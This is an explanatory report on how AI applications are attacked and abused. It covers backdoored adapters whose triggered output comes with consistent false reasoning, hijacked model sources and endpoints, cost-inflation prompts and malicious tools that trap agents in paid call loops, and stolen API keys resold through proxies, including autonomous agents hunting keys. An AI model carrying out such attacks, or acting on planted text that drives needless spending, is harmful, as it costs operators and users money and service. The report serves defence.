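Model tampering starts before anyone asks the model a question. Suppose the shop stops renting a model and downloads a free one to run on its own server. Some file formats for saved models can contain program code, which runs as soon as the shop's software loads the file. An attacker can use such a file to deliver ordinary malware that takes over the server.

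Attackers can also hijack a model through its repository name. Software often downloads a model using the publisher's name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes its account and the site lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can upload a different model at the same address. The shop's program then downloads that model at the next update, even though nobody at the shop made a mistake.

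An attacker who can change the shop's settings can hijack the model without altering it. He replaces the model provider's address with that of his own server, known as a compromised endpoint. His server then receives every customer's message along with the shop's API key. It can forward most requests to the real model and change only the answers that matter to him.

Small add-ons are a risk even when the main model is genuine. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that users attach to a free model to adapt it. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) studies malicious adapters, where the attacker leaves the original model untouched and publishes only an adapter containing a backdoor. When the trigger appears, the combined model produces the attacker's answer and a written chain of reasoning that supports it, so someone who checked the answer against the reasoning would find the two consistent. Further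 training on examples of safe reasoning is one possible remedy.

Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the 2025 compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installs. The attacker tampered with the assistant's published software, not with the parameters of the model behind it. The weakness was the same as with a reused repository name, since users trusted whatever arrived under a familiar name. Such an attack could reach many people, but the install count doesn't show how many were harmed.

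The shop can protect itself the way developers do with other downloaded software. It can keep its own copy of a model, record a checksum (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and refuse any file that does not match. It can also require file formats that store only numbers, and let very few people change the provider's address. A checksum cannot show that the model was clean when the shop first downloaded it, so using an adapter from an unknown publisher is still risky.

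### A class of its own, or an outcome?

Most of what people call model hijacking results from attacks that already have names. Access takeover is wallet abuse, and agent goal hijacking usually results from indirect prompt injection, otherwise from poisoned data or an altered model. Official wording can obscure this overlap. MeriTalk quotes NIST's centre as saying that agents may be susceptible to "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", which lists hijacking and backdoor attacks separately, although a backdoor is one way to hijack an agent.

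Task hijacking has a stronger case for being treated as a separate threat. Salem and colleagues concede that it needs the same access as data poisoning, but they distinguish the two by purpose: a poisoner wants to make the model worse at its job, while a hijacker wants it to do a second job and still do the first one well. They describe a backdoor as a special case of hijacking. This distinction holds only if poisoning means sabotage. Under the broader definition, which covers any change in later behaviour, Chameleon is data poisoning with an unusual goal, and the owner's best defence is still to control the data. The attack on the emotion-recognition models is harder to classify because it involves no poison and no injected instructions. An outsider who carries it out is using the model at the owner's expense. If the owner does it, the application has not been attacked, and the victims are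 the people in front of the camera.

Model tampering is the one use of "model hijacking" that the other four terms don't cover. A malicious adapter differs from data poisoning because its maker trains it on his own data, so the shop could audit every manual, review and training example it owns and find nothing. The adapter is arguably poisoned too, since it was trained on bad examples, and OWASP's main list puts data and model poisoning under one heading. A changed endpoint is even less like poisoning, because there may be no altered data or parameters anywhere. A stranger's server can answer the shop's customers even when the shop's prompts, filters and knowledge base are all in order.

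## How can an attacker inflate the cost of an AI application's requests?

An attacker can run up the shop's bill without altering its model, data or settings. The script that sends endless questions about kettles does this through the chat box, with requests the assistant is supposed to answer. Other attacks need far fewer requests, because they use ones that cost the shop much more to answer.

### What one request costs

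The cost of a customer's request is the sum over every model call it sets off:

cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Output includes hidden reasoning, the working that many models write before the answer and that the customer never sees.

If a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 1,500 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs $0.0045 + $0.0060, or about one cent ($0.0105). If the same 1,500 tokens lead the model to write 30,000, the call costs $0.0045 + $0.45, or about 45 cents, some 43 times as much. To reach the same bill through input alone, the attacker would have to send about 150,000 tokens, and the shop's program could easily reject a message that long.

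An attacker can raise the total cost by sending more requests, by making each call more expensive, or by making each request trigger more calls. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue divides "cost harvesting" in much the same way. *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of ordinary requests, *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers small numbers of expensive ones, and *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers agents that an attacker pushes into making needless tool calls or delegating tasks to themselves in a loop.

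### Many ordinary requests

Kelly and colleagues, who studied denial of wallet in serverless computing, calculated the cost of a slow attack of this kind. They imagined "leeches", programs that keep triggering a cloud function at a rate too low to set off a firewall. In their example, 1,000 machines each send 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks large photographs. At the cloud providers' published prices, the function's owner would owe roughly $40,000 after a month and more than $400,000 after a year.

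Running up the $40,000 monthly bill takes about 1.4 billion requests, because each one costs only about three-thousandths of a cent. Requests to a language model cost far more. At one cent each, 3.8 million requests would produce the same bill, which is 88 a minute for a month. At 45 cents each, the attacker would need only about 88,000, or two a minute. Most shops would notice the attack from the bill rather than from two extra visitors a minute in their traffic figures.

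A common defence limits how many requests can come from one internet address. This stops a single machine from flooding the service but does little against a thousand machines that each stay below the limit. Some firewalls adjust their limits to match recent traffic, but Kelly and colleagues point out that an attacker can increase the load gradually until the firewall treats it as normal. In one of their scenarios, a start-up also mistakes the fake traffic for growth and borrows money to expand before the traffic stops.

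### A few expensive requests

The idea of making a single input require more computation is slightly older. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that two inputs of the same size can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy. One reason is that language models read text as tokens rather than letters. A long word that the model's vocabulary covers well might take four tokens, but seven with a typo. Odd input can also lead to longer output, and each extra output token requires another pass through the network.

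Shumailov and colleagues found such inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps those that take the most energy or time to process. The resulting inputs often raised a language model's energy use and response time by a factor of 30. A 50-character input increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to six seconds. The researchers noted that providers can set a price per query because they know what an average query costs to run. An attacker who sends only worst-case queries therefore pays the average price for them.

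Those inputs matter less now. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of the older techniques depended on a translation-model design that current chatbots don't use, and that newer ways of splitting text into tokens handle misspellings better. Later attacks instead try to make the model write as much as possible.

An attacker can often inflate costs simply by asking for a long answer. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) tested nine kinds of ordinary-language request that invite long answers, such as requests for a huge number of items or the full text of an old book. It ran 100 prompts of each kind four times on nine models, with a limit of 5,000 output tokens. Answers to requests for a stated length often reached the limit, while answers to everyday questions rarely came close. Some models declined the task as too long and then wrote thousands of tokens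 anyway. None of these prompts breaks a safety rule, and a curious customer could innocently send one. At the assumed price, a 5,000-token answer costs 7.5 cents.

Models that reason before they answer can produce much more output. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at length. Such training normally slows as the puzzles improve, because the attacker has to wait for the target model to finish each time. In their timing test, the wait grew from 23 seconds to 191. They avoided it with a small predictor that takes about 0.2 milliseconds to estimate the length of a model's reasoning from its internal state.

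They tested the puzzles on ten models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Puzzles averaging 60 tokens led to about 17,100 tokens of output, and a set of somewhat longer puzzles led to about 18,800, which would cost 28 cents at the assumed price. The widely quoted ratio of output to input, 287 to 1, is high largely because the puzzles are so short. Questions from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, led the same models to write about 11,900 tokens, so the trained attacker's longer puzzles produced only around 57% more output than difficult but legitimate questions. Output from the longer puzzles also varied by model, from about 2,700 tokens to 30,900.

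ThinkTrap searches by trial and error for prompts that produce long replies, and it needs no access to the victim model's internals. It sends a short prompt, measures the length of the reply, adjusts the prompt and tries again. Against several of the eight models tested, Li and colleagues needed only 10,000 tokens of searching to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens. The search cost about two cents for DeepSeek R1 and ten cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts mostly failed on other models, except between models fine-tuned on the same data. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the search when the shop changed its model, but the low price makes that a weak deterrent.

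*From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (Mou, Ni and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that gives the model the persona of someone who doubts and rechecks everything. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, average output rose by a factor of 7.6, from 1,936 tokens to 14,785. On GPT-5 nano, it rose by a factor of only 2.5. The largest increase for any single request was by a factor of 208, but that is a poor guide to what an attacker could expect from a typical request.

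Mou and colleagues counted hidden reasoning and visible answers separately. An older attack that they ran for comparison made GPT-5 nano write about 9,000 reasoning tokens, three times its normal amount, while its visible answers shrank from 344 tokens to 103. Anyone monitoring only the chatbot's answers would see them get shorter and miss the extra reasoning.

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) likewise steers a model into self-doubt at the start of its reply and keeps it there. Replies to school-level arithmetic problems became up to 31.5 times longer when the attacker had the model's parameters, and up to 18.5 times longer without them. Such multiples are larger for easy problems because the normal answers are short.

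### Needless tool calls

All the attacks described so far work within one reply, so the model's maximum reply length limits the damage. But an agent writes a new reply for every tool call. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker exploits this by controlling one of the agent's tools.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets delivery dates from a courier's tracking tool, and an attacker has taken over the tool. When the assistant looks up a date, the tool returns a message saying that the lookup is still in progress and another call is needed. Each call must include a long piece of filler, which the model has to write. After several rounds, the tool returns the correct date and the assistant passes it on to the customer, who has waited longer than usual but has no other reason to complain.

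Zhou and colleagues tested this on six models with 464 tasks from two collections of tool-use problems. On one collection, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, 658 times as much. It still completed 78% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% normally. On the other collection, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 81,830 tokens instead of 260 and completed 96% of the tasks, down from 98%. The smallest increase for any model was about 65 times.

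At the assumed output price, the 658-fold increase raises the cost from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents. The ratio is so large because the normal tool call is tiny, but 86 cents is still a lot to pay to look up a delivery date. If a thousand customers a day asked for one, the shop would pay $860 a day. The tests used a simulated agent and tasks that needed only one tool, so a commercial agent may behave differently.

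#### Why a cap on each reply is not enough

The models in that experiment could write at most 16,384 tokens per reply. A chatbot that answers once can't exceed that cap, but an agent that makes n calls can write up to n × 16,384 tokens. Zhou and colleagues gave a rival attack six calls to match their own attack, which allows up to 98,304 tokens. If Mistral Large's 57,255 tokens were split evenly over six calls, each reply would have about 9,500 tokens and stay under the cap.

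The shop also pays to resend the earlier calls as input. If each of six calls adds 9,500 tokens and a seventh call writes the answer, the resent input totals about 200,000 tokens, which costs another 60 cents at full input price.

#### Paying again for the same tool result

Zhang and colleagues focused on this second cost in their September 2026 study. They call a tool result that stays in the context "persistent billable state", because the owner pays for it again at every later call. In their study, the attacker controls the results of a tool that the operator has already approved. The attacker uses it to return plausible but padded material and to encourage the agent to ask for the next page.

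In a small test that isolated the effect, the agent had to read a three-page document, and the tool added 400 tokens of padding to the first page. Each of the next three calls contained about 400 extra tokens, although the later pages had no padding. When the tool padded every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then to 1,214 tokens.

In such a short session, the padding costs less than a cent. But if every result adds 1,000 tokens, the agent resends 4.95 million tokens of tool results over a hundred calls, which costs almost $15 at the assumed price without discounts. An attacker can therefore raise the bill more by making the agent call repeatedly than by sending it one very large page.

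The main experiment had 243 runs with six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. In the most extreme run, the whole session used 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. This ratio does not compare an attacked session with a normal one. A normal session also uses more input tokens in total than in its first call, and a very short first call makes the ratio very large.

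The dollar figures are a better guide. Among 69 attacked sessions with listed prices, the median cost was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and normal four-turn sessions, the direct version of the attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%, and a version that starts with small results barely raised it. Some models also ended the attack on their own. Llama 3.3 70B did so within two turns in all nine runs of the direct version.

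Both studies assume that the attacker already controls a tool. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often that happens or explain why an attacker would use the tool to raise costs. Someone who could falsify a courier's replies, for example, might prefer to steal parcels. MITRE's entry describes an easier method, in which planted text tells an agent to make needless searches or repeat a task many times. An attacker could plant such text in a product review to raise the shop's costs, and the attack would then also be an indirect prompt injection.

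### Who pays for the extra tokens

Who pays for a long answer can vary. When an attacker uses the shop's chatbot, the shop pays the provider for every token and the attacker pays nothing. The provider earns revenue from the attack, at least until the shop disputes the bill. The attacker then cares less about a high ratio of output to input than about how much he can make the shop spend before it blocks him.

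An attacker who sends the prompt through his own pay-per-token account pays for the output himself, though he can still hurt the provider by occupying its hardware and slowing the service for others. With a flat monthly subscription, the provider bears nearly all the extra cost. This case most concerns Liu and colleagues, who model the provider's expense as proportional to all the tokens processed, whatever the subscriber has paid.

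They also simulated the effect on other customers of a server that handled one request at a time. If 10% of requests were malicious and replies could run to 32,000 tokens, the attacker took up 64% of the computing time and honest users got about half as many answers. Li and colleagues attacked their own real server with ten prompts a minute, which cut its output to as little as 1% of normal. The server ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards and started to run out of memory after about 80 prompts. The same attack would not bring down a large provider, which has far more capacity, but a shop that runs its own model on one machine is much closer to the test conditions.

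The victim can also be the user. Miao and colleagues describe a customer who pays for her own model access and gives the model a document or code repository that an attacker has altered. An untrustworthy reseller of model access could also add the attack to her requests. In these cases she sends the expensive request from her own account, so the provider has no obvious reason to doubt it.

### Which limits work

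No single limit covers all three forms of cost harvesting, mainly because each limit counts something different.

| Limit | Many ordinary requests | A few expensive requests | Needless tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each reply | No effect | Bounds the cost of each, if it counts hidden reasoning | Bounds each call but not the chain |
| Limit on requests per minute | Slows a single source; many slow sources get through | Weak, since a few requests are enough | Weak, since one request can start a long chain |
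| Token quota for each user | Works if new accounts are hard to get | Works | Bounds the loss, but may use up an innocent customer's quota |
| Limit on steps or spending in a session | Little effect if the attacker keeps opening sessions | Helps if the attacker continues in the same session | The main protection |
| Loop detection | No effect | Weak when the text does not repeat itself | Catches repeated calls; misses varied ones |

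*Output caps.* In Liu and colleagues' simulation, lowering the cap from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 reduced the attacker's share of computing time from 64% to 27%. On Li and colleagues' small server, a cap of 1,024 tokens hardly helped, and only a cap of 128, which they consider too short for a usable service, kept the service stable. But they were trying to keep an overloaded machine running. For a shop that pays by the token, a 1,024-token cap limits the output cost of each call to about 1.5 cents at the assumed price, however busy the provider's servers are.

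A strict cap is harder to set for a reasoning model, though the kettle questions hardly need such a model. In Mou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 nano used about 3,000 reasoning tokens on ordinary questions, so a cap of a few hundred would often cut it off before it answered.

Asking a model to be brief is less disruptive than cutting its reply off. Feiglin and colleagues added a reminder to be concise, which shortened the answers to most kinds of overlong request. On ordinary questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer fell from 647 tokens to 51, but its share of fully correct answers fell from 93% to 55%. GPT-5's answers became about 30% shorter with no loss of quality. A shop would have to test the reminder on its own model, and could not rely on it as a limit because the model may ignore it.

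*Quotas for each user.* A quota should count tokens or money rather than requests. If the shop allowed each visitor 100 requests a day, a visitor could cost it about $1 with ordinary requests or $45 with expensive ones, using the prices in the first example. A token quota applies the same limit to both. Attackers can get around it with fake accounts. If the quota is worth 50 cents a day, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can cost the shop $500 a day. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues think defenders should treat denial of wallet more like bot detection than like an ordinary flood of traffic.

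*Budgets for each session.* The program that runs an agent has to limit the whole chain of calls and enforce that limit before it makes the next call. Zhou and colleagues tried limits on total tokens and on the number of tool calls. These bounded the cost, but for most models the attack still often succeeded in using up as much of the budget as it could. A limit of 20,000 tokens can thus cut a 57,000-token attack to 20,000 tokens, but the shop still pays for wasted tokens on every attacked request. Monitors that look for unsafe behaviour flagged less than 3% of the attacked sessions, because an agent that fills in a tool's long form is doing nothing forbidden.

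Zhang and colleagues combined limits on input tokens, sudden growth in the input, tool calls, and spending. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed, at each of three levels of strictness. The growth limit usually acted first, often by the second turn, and it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal runs. They also designed sequences to stay just below particular limits. With all four limits in place and a spending limit of 10 cents, the most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents, because the program checks the total between calls and cannot undo a call it has already paid for.

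The simpler limits disrupted legitimate work more. A cap on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. In another test, a fixed budget of 10 cents stopped 9 of 24 legitimate tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten stages, so the owner paid for most of the work and got no result. A second budget released up to 16 cents as the agent passed stages that the program could verify, and 22 of the 24 tasks finished, compared with 13 under the fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues caution that the second budget also allowed more spending, so the test does not show that checking progress helped by itself.

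*Loop detection.* A detector can stop an agent that repeats the same call. It has more trouble with an agent that requests page 2, then page 3, then page 4, because legitimate research looks the same. Repetition within a single reply is not a much more reliable signal. Li and colleagues tried a detector that ends a reply when short sequences of words recur too often, but it delayed their server's collapse only slightly because the long replies repeated the same ideas in different words.

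They had more success with a scheduler that gives each request a fixed number of tokens, then moves it to the back of the queue. Other users get their turn sooner, although people with legitimate long requests wait longer. The expensive request still finishes, so the scheduler protects the provider's service but doesn't reduce the shop's bill.

The agent's program can also cut costs by shortening the history it resends with each request. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping every tool result, deleting old ones, and replacing them with short factual summaries written by ordinary code. On tasks with bulky results, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. But when tasks depended on earlier results, the agent completed only 2 of 12 with each of two providers if old results were deleted. With summaries, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

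Few tools come with this sort of protection. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects for connecting agents to tools, and found a working limit of any kind in 17 and a limit on cost in one. The maintainers of a widely used toolkit closed the researchers' report, saying that the application decides what goes back into the model's context. The shop's own program therefore has to keep a running total of the cost. It could allow 10 cents per conversation, nearly seven times the 1.5 cents that the coffee-machine question cost, and hand the customer to a member of staff when the money runs out. A cap on the shop's whole account would also limit the total loss, but reaching it could take the assistant offline for everyone.

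## How do thieves use and resell other people's paid AI access?

A running total in the shop's own program does not help if someone steals the shop's API key, because the thief sends requests straight to the model provider.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this kind of theft LLMjacking in May 2024. Thieves usually start with a leaked key or cloud credential and check which AI models it gives them access to. They then connect it to a proxy, a server that passes on other people's requests, and sell access to the proxy, leaving the account's owner to pay for the usage.

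### The first reported case

In Sysdig's case, the thieves got in through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied cloud credentials from the system running it. A cloud credential can be worth more than the shop's API key because it may also give access to databases, storage and servers. The thieves' software could check a credential against ten AI services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

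The software checked credentials without generating any text. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, it sent a request with an impossible setting. An access error meant that the credential could not use the model, while an error about the setting meant that the request had passed the permission check and the model was available. The software also checked whether the account kept a record of prompts, since Amazon's standard log shows that someone called a model but omits the text.

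Thieves use the proxy to sell access through a collection of such credentials. A customer sends a prompt to the proxy, which picks a stolen key, forwards the prompt to the model and returns the answer. Customers never see the keys, so they cannot take them and stop paying the seller. If one owner revokes a key, the proxy can switch to another. Sysdig found traffic that matched an open-source program of this kind, OAI Reverse Proxy, and took this as a sign that the thieves meant to sell access.

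Sysdig also estimated that such a theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The sum is:

(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Bedrock's initial quota let an account process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2. The model cost $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, and Sysdig used the midpoint, $0.016. Sysdig then multiplied by the minutes in a day and by four cloud regions, each with its own quota. The daily total would be $23,040 if the thief used only input tokens and $69,120 if he used only output tokens.

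The estimate therefore describes a thief who uses the whole quota in four regions every minute of the day. Sysdig called it a worst case, and no victim in the report had lost that much. In September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the possible cost to more than $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. The use Sysdig recorded came in bursts, with 61,000 of more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock arriving within three hours on 11 July.

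Some thieves had not checked whether the account recorded prompts, so Sysdig could read the prompts they sent. About 95% of the prompts were for role-play, much of it sexual. One user was working on a project at a Russian university, where sanctions had cut off legal access to the service. Sysdig concluded that the buyers included people in sanctioned countries and people a provider had banned, while other users wanted a model for free.

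### The Google and Mandiant cases

By November 2026, investigators had seen real charges of the size Sysdig had estimated. Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) after investigating thefts that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves' access. Companies tend to call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to what a typical stolen key costs its owner.

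In one incident, thieves made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). The bill for such an attack also depends on the length of each call. 500,000 calls would cost about $5,000 at one cent each, the price of an ordinary call in the previous section's example, and $225,000 at 45 cents each, the price of a call with a very long output. A thief who sells access to coding agents, which send long contexts and write a lot, can run up a far larger bill than one whose customers ask short questions.

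TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims the bill can reach six figures in six minutes. Google itself says "in a matter of hours", which fits the incidents better.

#### Getting more out of one credential

Providers limit how fast one account can call a model, so the thieves looked for ways to raise or avoid the limits. TechRadar describes a group that Google tracks as UNC6993, which tried to create more API keys and switch on more services in its victims' cloud projects. The group quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

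Another thief signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and chose premium models. He kept creating service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people, and soon deleting them, a method Google calls "burn and rotate." By the time an owner blocked one account, he would already have moved to the next. He also watched the victim's billing page to see how much he had spent.

In several incidents, the victim had never activated the AI services that the thief used. A company with no chatbot can therefore be a victim if a thief steals a cloud credential that has permission to activate a model.

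#### Mixers and Jet Night

Google found a division of labour between the people who break into companies and the people who sell the access. The sellers' services, which Google calls "LLM mixers", pool stolen credentials, measure each customer's usage and hide where requests come from.

One of these services, Jet Night, advertises unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) notes that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. At Claude Sonnet 5's price of $10 per million output tokens, $60 would buy an honest reseller six million output tokens, with nothing left for input. Sugue reports that one such service left a single victim with almost $1 million in model costs. A seller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover that bill.

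The business depends on a steady supply of new keys. Jet Night has admitted on its public channel to having outages. Google attributes these to victims noticing the theft and revoking their keys, according to *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026). Customers also have to trust the seller with their prompts, which all pass through the seller's server.

Jet Night's competitors include Poison Claude, which Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes as a service that forwards its customers' prompts to Anthropic. Its operators made a configuration mistake that revealed nearly 900 active users. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* documents an earlier campaign against model servers that their owners had left open or poorly protected on the internet. Thieves can use an open server without a key. The people behind the campaign scanned for these servers,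 tested them and resold access through their marketplace, silver.inc, which took PayPal and cryptocurrency, according to Sysdig.

Investigators outside Google have also found large bills. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports that Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled a case with nearly $1 million in charges. Unit 42 says stolen keys can reach proxy services within minutes.

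### Amazon's decoys

To study the thieves, Amazon's threat intelligence team set up decoy servers that looked like AI services and recorded the traffic they received between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Heaton reports that many requests came from agents built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing, and included the agents' own notes on their campaigns.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX takes a goal in ordinary language and turns it into commands, which its agents carry out with little human help. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its user has to connect it to one. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of criminal use, but copies still circulate.

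In the largest campaign Amazon observed, the agents ran on models they accessed with stolen keys while they searched for more keys. They graded each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to. They concentrated on gateways, which are programs such as LiteLLM that hold keys for several AI providers, and tried the default administrator passwords on them.

The thieves in Google's report sold access to customers, whereas the attackers in Amazon's used it themselves. Google and Mandiant worked with companies that had received the bills, so their report is better evidence of losses. Amazon's decoys show how attackers find and sort keys, but a decoy has no customers, and its costs can't be used to estimate a real victim's.

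The self-funding campaign may also be unusual among ARTEX users. The FBI reports that most of the attackers' installations ran on Chinese models, especially a low-cost family of DeepSeek models. Attackers content with cheap models have less reason to steal access to expensive ones.

#### How soon a thief finds a key

Amazon's agents treated a key as low in value once it had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because someone would already have used or revoked it. In a Stony Brook University experiment that Heaton describes, researchers hid working keys in 300 decoy software packages on eight public sites and did not advertise them. A bot tested one of the Amazon cloud keys 7.86 seconds after publication.

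The OpenAI keys lay unused for weeks, and then someone spent the whole balance in less than a day. The researchers suspect that thieves checked the keys and held them until they could resell them. A leaked key is therefore not safe to keep just because no one has used it for a month.

Thieves have sources besides published code. Google's list includes stolen access tokens for GitHub, the code-sharing site, which give access to private code that may contain more keys. One group set up a page that invited employees to join an AI users' group, sent them to their provider's real site and asked them to paste back a block of technical text. The text contained a login token, so the thieves could get into the account without a password or a code from the employee's phone.

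### Reselling access without stealing a key

Resellers can also gain access to paid models by signing up for accounts. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI product for people who plan software. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) says that fraud cost her tens of thousands of dollars in a year. Fraudsters opened accounts in bulk to collect free trials and resold her promotional codes.

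They also turned ChatPRD into a relay. A relay logs in to a product like an ordinary customer, sends it prompts from outside and passes the answers back, much as ChipotlAI Max did with Chipotle's free chatbot. The product's owner then pays for work that has nothing to do with the product. In Vo's case, some of that work went into making maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite. One fraudster connected a custom tool that ran ChatPRD around the clock.

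Vo says that a company selling AI is selling compute. She now uses software to classify suspicious behaviour in real time, and she has ended free trials. That is a big loss for a small company, because honest customers can no longer use them to try the product.

Vo's experience may be common. Singh (2026), in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, cites an estimate by the payments company Stripe that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies are linked to people with multiple accounts. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells fraud detection. The figure also counts accounts rather than people, so it overstates the share of people who cheat, and it does not measure how many tokens they use. Her advice to detect abuse at sign-up is still sensible, because each token costs the company money as soon as a fraudster uses it.

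Start-up credits are worth much more. Google gives AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic gives up to $100,000. Okta describes a reseller, Ecomagent.in, that says it can offer cheap unlimited use because it runs on such credits. According to Okta, fraudsters use bots to register fake accounts, pool the credits and send customers' prompts through the accounts.

### Who pays

The first loss falls on a different party depending on how the reseller gets access.

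| How the reseller gets access | Who pays first |
|---|---|
| A stolen key or cloud credential | The owner of the account |
| A model server that its owner left open | Whoever owns or rents the server |
| Free trials or a relay | The company behind the product, which owes its own model provider |
| Start-up credits from fake accounts | The provider that gave the credits |

The owner of a stolen key may be able to dispute the charge. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* reports a Reddit user's allegation that a stolen Google key led to $82,314.44 in charges in two days, compared with the usual $180 a month. Google said it had begun to detect leaked keys and block their use with its Gemini models, which may prevent later thefts but does not resolve existing bills.

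The $82,314 and the million-dollar totals in Google's report are charges, and they don't show what the owners finally paid. A refund would shift some or all of the loss to the provider, which has already run the models. Vo could not recover the cost of her free trials from the fraudsters who used them, and she had no stolen key to report.

### Protecting the key and the account

The best protection is to have no permanent key to steal. A cloud platform can give a program a temporary credential that expires within hours and then replace it automatically, so a copy in an old file soon stops working. The security software company Elastic has a detection rule, *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, that raises an alert when someone uses a permanent key to list the available models and then call one. The rule relies on most legitimate Bedrock programs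 already using temporary credentials.

Temporary credentials do not stop a fast thief. Heaton cites a case from Microsoft in which an attacker's agent went from searching for a secret to removing data from the victim's store of cloud keys in five minutes. A thief can also use a temporary credential to create a permanent one if its permissions allow, so the shop's chatbot should only have permission to call its model.

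If the shop has to use a permanent API key, it can keep the key out of its code and run a secret scanner, which searches code for text that looks like a key. When the scanner finds one, the shop should first revoke it with the provider, because deleting the key from the file leaves it in the code's history and doesn't stop anyone who copied it from using it. The shop should then look for keys and service accounts that nobody there created, because those may still work. One thief in Google's report disguised his extra account as an internal billing tool.

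#### Models and regions

The shop can also restrict what a stolen credential can run. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* recommends service control policies, which limit permissions across an organisation. With such a policy, the shop could allow one inexpensive model in one region and block the rest. In Sysdig's estimate, limiting the account to one region would reduce the worst case from $46,080 a day to $11,520. Thieves do look for other regions. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, found two scripts that tested stolen credentials in several regions and saved the ones that worked.

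In the Stony Brook experiment, thieves drained only AI keys with unrestricted permissions. This suggests that restricting permissions may help, though the thieves may just have taken the easiest keys first.

Leaving a model switched off is much weaker protection than blocking it. Sysdig saw thieves activate models themselves and warns companies not to treat activation as a security measure. If a policy blocks activation, the thief's failed attempts are a useful warning. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* looks for these refusals.

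Bedrock accepts two commands for calling a model, and McCloskey found thieves' tools that used each, so a log alert for only one will miss some thefts. Prompt logging may deter some resellers, because OAI Reverse Proxy's developers say it will not use an Amazon key with logging on. But Sysdig later saw thieves turn prompt logging off, which they can do only if the stolen credential has permission to change that setting.

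#### Limits and alerts

A spending alert notifies the owner but does not stop the spending. If a theft costs $100,000 a day and an alert sent at 11 p.m. is not read until 7 a.m., the thief spends about another $33,000 in between. Cloud billing figures can also lag behind actual use by several hours, so alerts on new keys, newly activated models and sudden jumps in the number of requests can arrive earlier than one based on the bill.

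A hard spending limit or prepaid credit works even when nobody is monitoring the account. If the shop's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day at 1.5 cents each, it normally costs $15 a day. A daily limit of $50 would leave room for a busy sale and keep a thief's spending below $50 a day. The limit has to cover the whole account, because a thief who uses "burn and rotate" can get around separate limits on each service account.

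The thief could still use up the $50 by morning and leave the shop's customers without an assistant. To reduce that risk, the shop can give its developers a separate account with its own key and budget. If a developer then published that key by mistake, a thief could spend only the developers' budget, and the customer with the coffee machine would still get her answer.

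## Is wallet abuse a security threat or a billing problem?

Wallet abuse clearly belongs with security if the attacker used a stolen key, though the question is fair because spending limits and separate budgets are ordinary financial controls. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that someone stole an API key in March from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. METR was not paying for the tokens, so it had no billing problem, but a stranger had a working copy of its key for weeks before anyone noticed.

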